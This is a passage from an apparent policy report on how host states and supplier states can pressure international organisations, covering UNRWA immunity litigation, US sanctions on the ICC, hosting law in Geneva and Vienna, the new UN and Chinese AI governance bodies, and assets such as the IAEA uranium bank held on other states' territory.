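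The Justice Department's letter relied on the Charter, which lets the General Assembly set up the "subsidiary organs" it needs for its own functions. The department argued that these functions are to discuss, recommend, commission studies and approve budgets, not to run schools or clinics, and that the Assembly cannot pass on a power it lacks. It concluded that UNRWA resembles a specialised agency and would need a presidential designation, which it has never had. The department added that UNRWA gets over 90 per cent of its core funding from voluntary contributions, signs its own contracts and has its own staff rules. It also cited the 1949 resolution that created UNRWA, in which the Assembly asked governments to grant the agency immunities, and argued that this request would have been unnecessary if the General Convention already covered UNRWA.

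Judge Analisa Torres rejected this position on 30 September 2025 and dismissed the case. She relied on the Convention's text and on the Assembly's many descriptions of UNRWA as a subsidiary organ, and gave little weight to either administration's view, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration’s Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case*. She held that the agency's officials were immune too. Because the Convention provided the immunity, the exceptions that *Jam* had opened did not apply, according to the law firm Debevoise's *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025).

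The plaintiffs appealed, and the appeal was still pending in April 2026. By then the government had made its argument in a second case, which other victims' families had brought in Washington. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 3 April, the government called the New York decision wrong and noted that it does not bind a judge in Washington. It added that UNRWA had made separate immunity agreements with Egypt, Lebanon and Israel, all of which had already joined the Convention, and that several courts in the Middle East held in the 1950s that the agency was not a UN organ. UNRWA filed its response three weeks later, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents another defendant in the case.

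The historical points have some force, but the main argument would exclude too much. The Assembly has run operational bodies since it founded the children's agency UNICEF in 1946, and American governments supported the immunity of such bodies for decades. The International Court of Justice advised in 1954 that the Assembly could create a tribunal to judge staff disputes, although the Assembly is not a court. Transnational Litigation Blog predicts that the appeals court will have "little difficulty" in affirming the New York ruling. But if the Washington judge disagreed, UNRWA could be immune in one city and open to lawsuits in the other until a higher court resolved the conflict.

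The US government also argued that courts should give its reading of a treaty "great weight", even when it has just changed that reading. If judges accept this, protection under the General Convention will depend partly on who is president, as protection under the 1945 Act already does. *On UNRWA's Immunity*, a post on Transnational Litigation Blog, argues that the dispute belongs before the International Court of Justice, whose opinion would be decisive under section 30 of the Convention. But the American court that declined to enforce the duty to arbitrate in 1988 might not consider itself bound by such an opinion either.

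The government says in its filing that its reasoning does not necessarily affect bodies other than UNRWA, and that those with "more typical functions" have a stronger claim to protection. On this reasoning, a UN panel that assessed the risks of AI would be safe, since the Charter lists commissioning studies among the Assembly's functions. A UN body that operated data centres would be at risk, because the Charter gives the Assembly no more power to run computers than to run clinics.

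### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

Unlike lawsuits, sanctions can affect an organisation even where no court has jurisdiction over it, as long as it uses companies that fear the state imposing them. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, is based in The Hague under a headquarters agreement with the Netherlands. The United States has never joined it. In November 2024 the Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. On 6 February 2025 President Trump responded with Executive Order 14203, which authorised sanctions on people involved in the Court's work on the United States and its allies.

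The sanctions freeze whatever a listed person owns within American jurisdiction and forbid Americans to provide that person with money, goods or services. Wilful violations carry a maximum prison sentence of twenty years. Companies elsewhere often comply because they use American suppliers or need access to dollars. Quell (2025) reports in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* that British banks blocked the accounts of Karim Khan, the Court's chief prosecutor and the first person listed. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the Court, told *Le Monde* that Expedia had cancelled a hotel booking in France.

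Citing Court staff, Quell also reported for the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's e-mail address and that Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the Court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. A company spokesperson said Microsoft had been in touch with the Court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official".

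The two versions may not conflict, since Smith was referring to the Court, which remained a customer, and the staff to one person's account. Microsoft did not explain who had disconnected Khan, and the Court may have done it to protect everyone else's service. Either way, an order signed in Washington led to an official in The Hague losing a work tool, without any American officer going near the building.

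In autumn 2025 the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany. *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (Open Source For You, 2025) reports that the change covers about 1,800 workstations. It removes Microsoft's ability to cut off the Court's email and documents, but it does not protect the Court's access to banks. JusticeInfo also describes a wider dependence on American technology companies in the Court's daily work. Even so, Quell's headline was too strong, because in October 2025 the Court convicted a Sudanese militia leader, Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, after a trial that began in 2022.

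On 18 August 2026 the United States sanctioned the Court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye. It had already sanctioned eight judges, by the Law Society of Ireland's count in *ICC’s ‘deep concern’ at fresh US sanctions* (2026). A month before the new sanctions, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had promised to dismantle the Court "brick by brick", according to Al-Monitor's *US sanctions International Criminal Court president, top lawyer* (2026). The Court called the new sanctions a "flagrant attack" on its independence, Corder (2026) reports in *ICC slams US decision to sanction court's president, prosecution lawyer*.

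These sanctions again named individuals, not the Court. But US Treasury guidance warns Americans against entering contracts that a listed person signs, even on behalf of an unlisted organisation. The Court's registrar, who runs its administration, can sign instead. If the United States listed the whole Court, having the registrar sign would no longer be enough, and American companies would need a licence to keep serving it.

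In July 2025 the United States also used the same order to sanction Francesca Albanese, a UN human rights expert whose report had accused American companies, including Lockheed Martin and Caterpillar, of complicity in Israeli abuses. A federal judge blocked the listing as a probable violation of free speech, but in June 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026) let the government enforce it during the appeal, apart from licences it had issued for two other people. The General Convention protects UN experts from legal process over what they write for the UN, but the United States could answer that a sanctions listing is not legal process. An AI body's inspectors could face similar sanctions, because their job would include writing unwelcome reports about American companies.

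American courts may yet limit the sanctions programme. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026) reports that the organisation and three other groups filed a suit against it on 11 August. They are seeking relief from a court of the country that imposed the sanctions, and the ICC has no treaty with that country to invoke.

### Host and supplier

The Netherlands could do little about this. Its agreement with the Court limits what Dutch officials may do, but they were not the ones withholding services. Dutch ministers publicly opposed the sanctions. The most relevant legal tool is the European Union's 1996 blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with foreign sanctions that the EU has listed. Slovenia, whose national Beti Hohler is one of the sanctioned judges, called on the EU to use the statute in June 2025, but the European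 Commission had not done so by the end of that year.

Listing the sanctions would have helped only partly. The EU listed American sanctions on Iran in 2018, and most large European companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the American market. The Dutch government could also provide some services itself, such as space on its servers or accounts at a state-owned bank, though the bank would still worry about its access to dollars.

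In this dispute the United States is a supplier state, meaning one that controls something an organisation needs but does not host it. A host has usually signed a headquarters agreement, so the organisation can at least name the clause the host has broken, but a supplier may have promised nothing. The ICC has no equivalent of section 21 to invoke against the United States, and the American government could act without first deciding whether to breach an agreement.

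Dependence on a supplier can be easier to escape than dependence on a host, because the organisation does not have to move. The Court was able to change its office software while staying in The Hague because a substitute already existed. An AI body could not replace its chips in the same way, since American companies design most of the advanced ones and American export rules can apply to them abroad.

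One state can be both an organisation's host and the home of its suppliers, as the United States is for the UN in New York. The UN has treaty protection against some of what its host does, but most of that protection concerns land, people, property and lawsuits. It does not oblige an American software company to keep the UN as a customer. An AI body in a friendly country with good courts and a generous headquarters agreement would have the same gap in its protection, and the government able to exploit it might not be a member of the body.

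## Neutral hosts and the option of moving

Governments that resent American control over access to the UN usually suggest moving to Geneva or Vienna. The great powers recognised Swiss neutrality in 1815, Austria declared its own in 1955, and both countries now treat hosting as part of their foreign policy. A move there could make a large difference to who can attend a meeting, but it would not have kept Microsoft or a British bank from worrying about American sanctions.

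### What Geneva and Vienna offer

Switzerland had housed international organisations for more than a century before it gathered its rules into one statute, the Host State Act of 22 June 2007. The Act's English text (United Nations, 2008) lists thirteen kinds of institution that may receive privileges, including intergovernmental organisations, international courts and independent commissions. The Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, can make their premises, property and archives inviolable. It can also exempt them from lawsuits, taxes and customs duties, and exempt their staff from Swiss entry and residence rules. The Act lets the cabinet grant all this in a treaty with the organisation itself, which should make negotiation quick.

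Under the Swiss Act, Switzerland does not have to be a member of the organisation, whereas the American statute of 1945 covers only bodies in which the United States takes part. But the Swiss conditions leave a lot to the government's judgement. The organisation's purposes must be non-profit and "of international utility", and its presence must be "of special interest to Switzerland". The government decides case by case how extensive the privileges are, based partly on the importance of the organisation's role in international relations, and it may limit how long they last. Because the Act allows generous privileges but does not guarantee them, an organisation would be wise to sign its agreement before it moves in.

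Some bodies without a founding treaty can also qualify. To count as an "international institution", a body needs a structure like an intergovernmental organisation's, governmental functions and international recognition, which can come from a UN resolution. Gavi, which finances vaccines in poor countries and brings together governments, companies and foundations, obtained this status in 2009. An AI body that governments set up with universities or companies could try the same route. The Act denies privileges to non-governmental organisations, including private campaign groups, though it lets them receive subsidies.

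One article deals with the people who lose out when an organisation is immune. It requires the Federal Council, when signing a headquarters agreement, to ensure that the organisation adopts suitable measures for settling private-law disputes. For an AI body with paying customers, that would probably mean arbitration.

The rules on land are stricter. An organisation may buy only as much as its official activities need. The foreign ministry consults the canton, the Swiss equivalent of a state or province, and the ministry's approval depends on building permits and safety clearance. This process is a formality for an office block, but a canton that did not want a data centre on its electricity grid could delay one for years without infringing any immunity.

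The Act also allows the Swiss government to make interest-free building loans, repayable within 50 years, either directly or through FIPOI, a Geneva foundation that builds and manages premises for international organisations. The government can also provide staff, premises and equipment as gifts. It had already been giving such support for many years before the Act, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Host State Act*. Switzerland lent about 400 million francs towards the renovation of the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, which was planned to cost 837 million. The United States lent the UN 65 million dollars without interest in 1948 to build in Manhattan. Such a loan gives the organisation a building it might not otherwise afford, but it also leaves the organisation in debt to its host for decades.

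Austria's best-known subsidy is the rent it charges for the Vienna International Centre, which opened in 1979. The UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons, pay one schilling a year (now seven euro cents) on a 99-year lease. The length of the lease is probably worth more to them than the low rent, because a landlord who could end the lease next year would have leverage over them whatever the rent.

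The IAEA signed its headquarters agreement with Austria in December 1957. Much of it follows the UN's agreement with the United States, including an inviolable seat, arbitration by three people and the same priority for utilities as essential government agencies receive. The agreement describes the seat as extraterritorial, but Austrian law still applies inside unless the agreement or the agency's own regulations displace it. The entry clause improves on the American one because it obliges Austria to facilitate entry into Austrian territory and residence there, while the American clause covers transit to and from the headquarters district. A host that had signed the Austrian wording would find it much harder to defend a 25-mile travel limit.

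### Admitting unwelcome delegates

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, several European countries hosting meetings of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) had to decide whether to admit Russian delegates. The OSCE is a security body of 57 states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States.

Britain refused visas to the Russian delegation when it hosted the annual session of the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly in Birmingham that July. Poland kept Russian parliamentarians out of a meeting in Warsaw in November. A week later it kept the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, out of a meeting of ministers in Łódź, and Russia's ambassador to the OSCE attended in his place.

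The parliamentarians next met in Vienna on 23 and 24 February 2023, the second day being the first anniversary of the invasion. Austria issued visas to a Russian delegation of 18, of whom 15 were under European Union sanctions. Before the meeting, 81 delegates from 20 countries had asked the Austrian government to keep the Russians out. Austria replied that, as the OSCE's host, it had a legal duty to admit them. The Ukrainian and Lithuanian delegations boycotted the sessions.

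Austria's legal position also differed from Britain's and Poland's, so neutrality may not fully explain the difference. Austria is the OSCE's permanent host and has a headquarters agreement with it, while Britain and Poland were each hosting a single event. The EU's travel ban exempts member states that have to admit someone as host of an international organisation, and it expressly extends this exemption to the OSCE's host country. Poland could have used a discretionary exemption for a meeting that it chaired, but chose not to.

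Later meetings suggest that political will matters at least as much as neutrality. North Macedonia, a NATO member, admitted Lavrov to the OSCE ministers' meeting in Skopje in 2023, and neutral Malta admitted him to the 2024 meeting. In July 2025 Switzerland let in Valentina Matviyenko, the speaker of Russia's upper house, for a conference of parliamentary speakers in Geneva, although she was on its own sanctions list.

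Austria took Russian spying seriously. Three weeks before the Vienna meeting, it had ordered out the two Russian diplomats at the UN whose case the Secretariat took up. In 1953 the UN's lawyers had urged roughly the same approach on the United States, which was to admit delegates and expel those who abused their stay. Austria's conduct is decent evidence that a host with real security worries can tolerate that arrangement. It does not prove that the United States could, because New York draws more delegations and probably more intelligence officers.

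### What neutrality cannot keep out

A neutral host has fewer disputes of its own to draw the organisation into. But it is also usually small, so a larger power that dislikes the organisation can pressure the host instead.

The League of Nations' founding treaty fixed its seat in Geneva, made its buildings inviolable and let its Council move the seat at any time. In 1938 Switzerland returned to strict neutrality, and the Council released it from any duty to join in sanctions. By the summer of 1940, after Germany had defeated France, the Axis powers and their clients controlled nearly all the land around Switzerland. The Swiss government feared that hosting the League, which Hitler despised and had taken Germany out of, would give Germany a grievance, so it pressed the League to avoid politics and keep its activity in Geneva to a minimum.

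Swiss pressure helped drive much of the League's work out of Geneva without any official forcing entry to its building. That pressure was only part of the cause, because the League's own Secretary-General, Joseph Avenol, had been dismissing staff and seeking an accommodation with the Axis before he resigned. The League's economists left for Princeton, New Jersey, at the invitation of the university and other research institutions there. The International Labour Organization asked to move to Washington, was turned down, and went to Montreal. A small staff stayed in Geneva under Seán Lester, an Irish diplomat, until the League dissolved in 1946. Most of the work that survived was work that staff could take with them and resume in borrowed offices.

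Neutrality also depends on whether other states still believe in it. On 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion of Ukraine, the Swiss government adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia. Neutrality in the legal sense forbids a state to join a war or arm one side, but not to impose sanctions. Russia nevertheless put Switzerland on its list of unfriendly states and rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow. Talks in Geneva on a Syrian constitution stopped after Russia objected to the venue. Swiss sanctions allow exceptions for official travel, as Matviyenko's visit showed, but they do not oblige a Swiss bank to open an account for an employee whose name resembles one on the sanctions list.

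Switzerland and Austria are also limited as hosts because they are landlocked, so delegates must cross other states' territory or airspace to reach them. Switzerland had not refused entry to Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, but on 1 March 2022 he cancelled a trip to UN meetings in Geneva because EU states had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft. He spoke by video instead.

Both countries also belong to the Schengen area, whose members issue a common short-stay visa and have abolished routine checks at their shared borders. A consulate normally has to refuse that visa to anyone another member has listed for exclusion, but the host can issue a visa valid only in its own territory where an international obligation requires it. The Swiss or Austrian government can therefore keep its promise to the organisation, but the delegate may need a direct flight from outside the area, because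 the limited visa does not allow entry at Frankfurt to take a connecting flight.

Larger powers have also exploited trust in neutral countries. From 1970 the American and West German intelligence services secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments. Many customers bought from it partly because it was Swiss. A Swiss parliamentary committee found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known of the arrangement since 1993. Austrian newspapers reported in 2018 that German intelligence had monitored about 2,000 phone, fax and e-mail connections in Austria between 1999 and 2006, some of them at the IAEA.

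Economic pressure is more open. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods. In November it agreed to reduce the tariff to 15 per cent, after Swiss companies promised large investments in America. The dispute had nothing to do with international organisations, but it might make the Swiss government hesitate to defend a hosted organisation that Washington dislikes.

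An AI body in a neutral country could depend on US export policy for its chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into tiers for the export of advanced AI chips. It put 18 allies in the top tier, with few restrictions. Switzerland and Austria, the two obvious neutral hosts, were not among them and would have faced caps on what their data centres could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before its main requirements took effect, but for four months both countries were worse places to build a large data centre than top-tier countries such as Belgium or Japan.

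Geneva is still no worse a host city than New York for an organisation whose work is mainly meetings and documents. The main risk to such an organisation comes from its host's own disputes, and Switzerland has few. An organisation with a large physical plant has to give more weight to threats from third countries, and a small host offers little protection against them.

### Geneva, Shanghai and the new AI bodies

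The UN's two new AI bodies have no headquarters that countries could bid to host. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI research, and an annual meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It asked the Secretary-General to support both from existing parts of the UN. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026, alongside an International Telecommunication Union summit, and the second for New York in 2027.

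Because the panel and the dialogue belong to the UN, they need no headquarters agreement of their own. The General Convention protects the panel's members in any state that has joined it, probably as experts on missions for the UN. Alternating between cities is a sensible precaution, whether or not anyone intended it as one. It also means that American consulates will decide who gets a visa in time for New York in 2027, a year after the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

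Geneva's claim to host an international AI body rests on the institutions already there, including the International Telecommunication Union and the diplomatic missions of most UN members. Switzerland has also committed to hosting the 2027 AI summit, part of a series that began at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. A summit creates no organisation and needs no permanent seat, so hosting one is more a bid for attention than for a particular institution. It would still put Switzerland in a good position if governments later decided to create an AI body.

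China has gone further and founded an organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China proposed it in July 2025, when it was still "exploring Shanghai's suitability" as the headquarters, in the words of CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the new body as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there.

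The signatories included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia (Caixin Global, 2026), as well as Belarus, Serbia and Cuba (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). Iran and Sudan were among the states that had trouble getting their leaders or ministers into New York that year, so they may have valued a venue that does not require US visas.

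The organisation's legal status was still incomplete in November. On 6 November the Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the agreement establishing it, in a one-sentence decision published in 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, quote a foreign ministry spokesman who said that there were 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify. He added that China would work to get the organisation into operation, so in practice it was still being set up. A signature commits a state to little until it ratifies, so for now China is the organisation's initiator, host and first fully committed member.

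Caixin Global notes that the new body operates outside the UN system. The General Convention therefore does not cover it, so its immunities must come from the founding agreement, Chinese law or a separate treaty with China. The official Chinese accounts of the signing and ratification do not mention a headquarters agreement. China has signed such agreements before, including one in 2016 with the New Development Bank, which Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa set up in Shanghai.

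That bank also shows that a Chinese headquarters gives an organisation only limited protection from American pressure. In March 2022 it suspended new business in Russia, one of its founding members, citing uncertainties and restrictions. It probably had little choice, because it raises much of its money from investors who need to stay on good terms with Washington.

China's leverage over the AI organisation depends on what the organisation keeps in Shanghai. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. IT之家's *总部设上海，世界人工智能合作组织未来将鼓励共建开源生态* (2026), which relays a report from state television, adds staff training, joint research and matching countries that need AI services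 with those that offer them. It also reports that membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's own AI development. These plans do not include inspecting laboratories or holding model weights, so the host would have little to seize.

China's influence is more likely to come from being the largest technology supplier among the members. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that there are more than 6,200 Chinese AI companies. When the organisation matches a member with a provider, the provider will often be Chinese. Secretary-General Guterres, who attended the signing, said that a "handful of countries" could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table. An organisation that depends on one country for its building, its visas and most of its technology fits awkwardly with that principle, whether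 it is based in Shanghai or New York.

### The terms for leaving New York

An organisation that could credibly leave would have some leverage of its own. Section 23 of the 1947 headquarters agreement lets the UN decide whether to move. In February 2025 Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill that would withdraw the United States from the UN and repeal the legislation behind the agreement. Congress has not passed it, and even if it did, the agreement would still bind the United States under international law.

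The exit terms still favour the host, because the United States can claim the land if the seat moves. Under section 22, as the United Nations accepted it, either side can ask for the land to be transferred to the United States. If neither did, the land would go to the city, or failing that to the state, and the UN could look for another buyer only if none of them wanted it. The arbitrators of section 21 would settle any dispute over the price, but the United States refused to join that procedure in 1988. If it again declined to name an arbitrator, it could delay the money while the UN was trying to pay for a new building.

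The old site would also lose its protection quickly, because the agreement's rules stop applying to any part of the district once the UN disposes of it. Section 24 ends the whole agreement only if the seat leaves American territory, so a move from Manhattan to San Francisco would not trigger it, though the United States could still claim the land.

The agreement sets no period of notice. The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar gap in 1980, in an advisory opinion on an office of the World Health Organization (WHO) in Alexandria. Egypt had hosted the office, which served the eastern Mediterranean, under a 1951 agreement. After Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979, other Arab governments wanted to move the office to another country. Section 37 of that agreement required a year of negotiation and then two years' notice before either side could end it. Egypt's opponents argued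 that section 37 covered only revisions of the agreement, not the removal of the office, so the WHO could leave at once.

The Court thought the larger question was what rules applied to a transfer, whichever reading of section 37 was right. It derived those rules from the relationship between an organisation and its host. The WHO and Egypt had relied on each other for decades, so they owed each other good faith. By twelve votes to one, the judges advised that the two had to consult on whether and how the office could move. If the WHO then decided to go, they had to negotiate an orderly transfer that did as little harm as possible to the office's work and to Egypt's interests. Whichever side wanted the move had to give the other reasonable notice. The Court did not set a period, because it depended on the circumstances, but it pointed to section 37 and the general law of treaties for guidance.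 That law requires at least twelve months' notice when a treaty has no withdrawal clause but still allows withdrawal.

The office stayed in Alexandria until 2001, when it moved to Cairo. The opinion let the organisation decide whether to leave and gave Egypt no veto. But it removed the threat of a sudden departure, and delay usually helps the host because governments' anger fades. The Arab League, which had the same quarrel with Egypt, acted faster. It moved its headquarters from Cairo to Tunis in 1979 and returned in 1990.

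The same duties would probably apply to the UN in New York. They also bind the host, which matters for organisations whose agreements, unlike the UN's, let the host end the arrangement. Under these duties, a government that wanted an AI body to leave could not end the agreement by cutting off the body's electricity the next day.

### Calls to leave, and what they would cost

The American refusal to admit the Palestinian leadership in 2025 revived calls for a move. Luxembourg's foreign minister, Xavier Bettel, suggested a special session of the General Assembly in Geneva. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, wanted to move the whole headquarters out of New York after the United States revoked his visa that September. A session in Geneva would need a majority vote, conference rooms and accommodation, while moving the headquarters would need a new host, the relocation of several thousand staff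 and, because it would affect the budget, a two-thirds majority in the Assembly.

The UN's renovation of its New York headquarters, which ended in the mid-2010s, gives a sense of what a move might cost. It cost about 2.15 billion dollars, even though the UN already owned the buildings. The UN's regular budget for 2026 was about 3.45 billion dollars. In January 2026 Guterres warned governments that the organisation might run out of cash within months, largely because members had not paid their dues. The United States owed the most, so the host's own debts make it harder for the UN to afford to leave.

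A move would also burden member states. Nearly all of them keep a mission in New York, but some small states have none in Geneva or Vienna. A move meant to give every country equal access might leave the poorest without a resident diplomat at the UN for a few years.

New York would also lose if the UN left. The mayor's office estimated in 2016 that the UN and the missions around it added $3.69 billion a year to the city's economy and supported about 25,000 jobs. This gives the UN limited bargaining power, because the losses would fall on the city, while the federal government issues the visas. The federal government benefits in other ways from hosting the UN, such as easy access to foreign leaders every September, but some of its current officials do not seem to value these benefits much.

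Some UN staff are leaving New York anyway, to save money. Under a cost-cutting programme that Guterres launched in March 2025, the Secretariat asked departments in New York and Geneva which posts could move to cheaper cities. The UN population fund and UN Women had already decided to send part of their headquarters staff to Nairobi. These moves slowly reduce the number of employees who depend on American visas, but they do little for delegates, who still have to travel to New York for meetings of the General Assembly and the Security Council.

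The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a better example of counter-leverage. In 2013 Qatar offered to build it a new headquarters in Doha and pay for the move from Montreal. Some delegates had complained about Canadian visas and taxes, and Arab governments disliked Canada's support for Israel. The move needed the support of three-fifths of the members. Canada lobbied hard, and Qatar withdrew its offer in May, the same month Canada signed a new agreement on ICAO's premises that ran to 2036. Canada took the threat seriously because a rich rival had offered to pay for the move and because Canada wanted to keep the organisation. The UN has had no comparable offer for its whole headquarters, and it is less clear that its host would compete to keep it. An AI body would find it even harder to threaten to move if it had to move chips as well as people.

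Smaller moves, such as holding a single meeting or session elsewhere, are more believable. The Security Council may meet anywhere, and in May 1990 it met in Geneva to hear Arafat. The General Assembly had moved its 1988 debate on Palestine there too. Under the Assembly's rules, any member can propose holding a regular session away from headquarters, and the session moves if a majority agrees within 30 days. The proposal must be made at least 120 days before the session opens, which means by May for a September session. The American refusals of 2025 and 2026 came in late August and September, so a government that wanted to use this rule would have had to act on the previous year's refusals.

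## Strategic material and data held on another state's territory

Organisations, governments and companies have sometimes kept assets far more valuable than an office building on territory that another state controls. Four of these arrangements resemble hosting an AI data centre in another state. The IAEA, the nuclear agency in Vienna, keeps reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, held Czechoslovak gold in London. Estonia backs up state records in Luxembourg. Swift, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, used to store a full copy of them in the United States.

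| Asset | Location | Physical custodian | Legal protection | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA reactor fuel | Oskemen, Kazakhstan | A Kazakh metallurgical plant | Host agreement of 2015 | No known attempt at seizure |
| Czechoslovak gold deposited with the BIS | London | The Bank of England | Treaty immunity from seizure | Transferred to Germany in 1939 on an order given under duress |
| Estonian state records | Luxembourg | The Luxembourg government's data centre | Bilateral agreement of 2017 | No known attempt at entry |
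| Payment messages | The United States and the Netherlands, later also Switzerland | Swift | Ordinary national law, with no immunity | US subpoenas from 2001 |

### Reactor fuel in Kazakhstan

A member state can buy from the IAEA's uranium bank only if exceptional circumstances cut off the fuel for its power stations and it can find no other seller. The buyer must have a comprehensive inspection agreement with the agency and no open questions about its compliance.

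According to the IAEA, the bank holds 90 metric tons of low-enriched uranium, enough to power a large city for three years. It is stored as uranium hexafluoride in 60 cylinders. At most 4.95 per cent of the uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, compared with about 90 per cent in a typical weapon. The French company Orano delivered the first 32 cylinders in October 2019, and Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, delivered the other 28 that December (IAEA, 2019).

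The IAEA and Kazakhstan signed the host agreement in August 2015. Its text is in Kazakhstan's ratifying law, *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016). The IAEA owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate it, whether by police action, court order or new legislation. Otherwise Kazakh law applies at the site, and Kazakh authorities are responsible for safety and security.

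Employees of the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, not IAEA staff, move, weigh and sample the cylinders, so the agreement needed a looser entry rule than the one that protects the UN in New York. The agreement makes the bank inviolable but lets three groups enter without the consent of the IAEA's Director General: plant staff doing contracted work, Kazakh regulators making inspections, and people responding to an emergency. The plant must record these visits and report them to the IAEA as soon as possible. The IAEA may also seal its property and install equipment to detect theft, sabotage or seizure. The seals and equipment could not stop the Kazakh army from taking the uranium, but the IAEA would soon know it was gone.

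Kazakhstan has promised the IAEA more than the United States promised the UN in 1947. American officials only have to use whatever powers they have to keep the UN supplied with utilities. Kazakhstan has to ensure that a licensed operator and working equipment are always available, and that the plant's duties are carried out if it closes. It also pays for storage, electricity and heating, for which the IAEA owes one euro a year.

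The agreement also prevents either side from stalling arbitration as the United States did under section 21. If one side chooses an arbitrator and the other has not done so six months later, the first side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to choose one.

The terms for leaving favour the host more. The agreement lasts ten years and renews for another ten unless one side gives notice at least a year before the term ends. It took effect on 31 January 2017, so unless either side gave notice by January 2026, it will run until 2037. Kazakhstan can therefore have the uranium removed once a decade without giving a reason, and the IAEA would have to pay for the removal. Kazakhstan pays only if its own breach forces the uranium out.

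Moving the uranium also requires the cooperation of other states. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA made transit agreements with Russia and China before it bought any fuel. The first shipment went by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and by train to Kazakhstan, according to the IAEA. If a country needed the bank because Russia had stopped selling it fuel, the replacement might have to cross Russia. If Russia stopped the train, the IAEA could cite the transit agreement but could not enforce it. Kazatomprom has sent its own uranium west across the Caspian Sea, which avoids Russia but requires the consent of the countries on the other side. The IAEA must also give Kazakhstan a list of planned exports at least 90 days ahead, so it could not remove the fuel quickly in a crisis even if neighbouring countries cooperated.

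These promises are untested. A spokesperson for the plant said that no state had requested fuel since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. Kazakhstan has therefore never had to release a shipment against a powerful neighbour's wishes.

Kazakhstan also has little reason to take the fuel. It is the world's largest producer of natural uranium, has no working nuclear power station, and lacks the enrichment plant it would need to turn the fuel into weapons material. Seizure would also damage its reputation as a safe place for nuclear material, which may matter more to it than the fuel. In June 2026 RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A* reported that Kazakhstan had come up as a possible custodian for Iran's uranium under a deal between Tehran and Washington. Some of Iran's stock is much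 closer to weapons grade, so holding it would be a harder test.

### Czechoslovak gold in London

Governments set up the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in 1930 to handle Germany's reparations for the First World War, but it soon became mainly a bank for central banks. Switzerland granted it a charter under a convention with the founding governments, including Britain and Germany. Article 10 of the charter makes the bank's property and its customers' deposits immune "in time of peace and in time of war" from expropriation, seizure, confiscation and similar measures. It also bars restrictions on moving gold in or out. Disputes between the bank and the Swiss government go to arbitration.

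The charter covered what a government might do to the bank, but it did not settle who could give orders about a deposit when a customer fell under foreign occupation. German troops entered Prague on 15 March 1939. Within days the Czechoslovak National Bank ordered the BIS to transfer part of the gold it held there to the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, and the BIS did so. The BIS acknowledges in its own history that the Czechoslovak bankers had acted under duress.

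The Bank of England held the gold in London under the BIS's name. On 21 March it received a request to move about £5.6 million of gold from the BIS's account No. 2 to its account No. 17. The BIS's *Note on gold shipments and gold exchanges* explains that moving gold between central banks' accounts was part of its normal business, so the request looked like any other. An internal history by the Bank of England records that its officials were fairly sure whose account No. 2 was, but considered this "no business of theirs". About £4 million of the gold then went to banks in Belgium and the Netherlands, and the Reichsbank's side sold the rest in London, according to The Independent.

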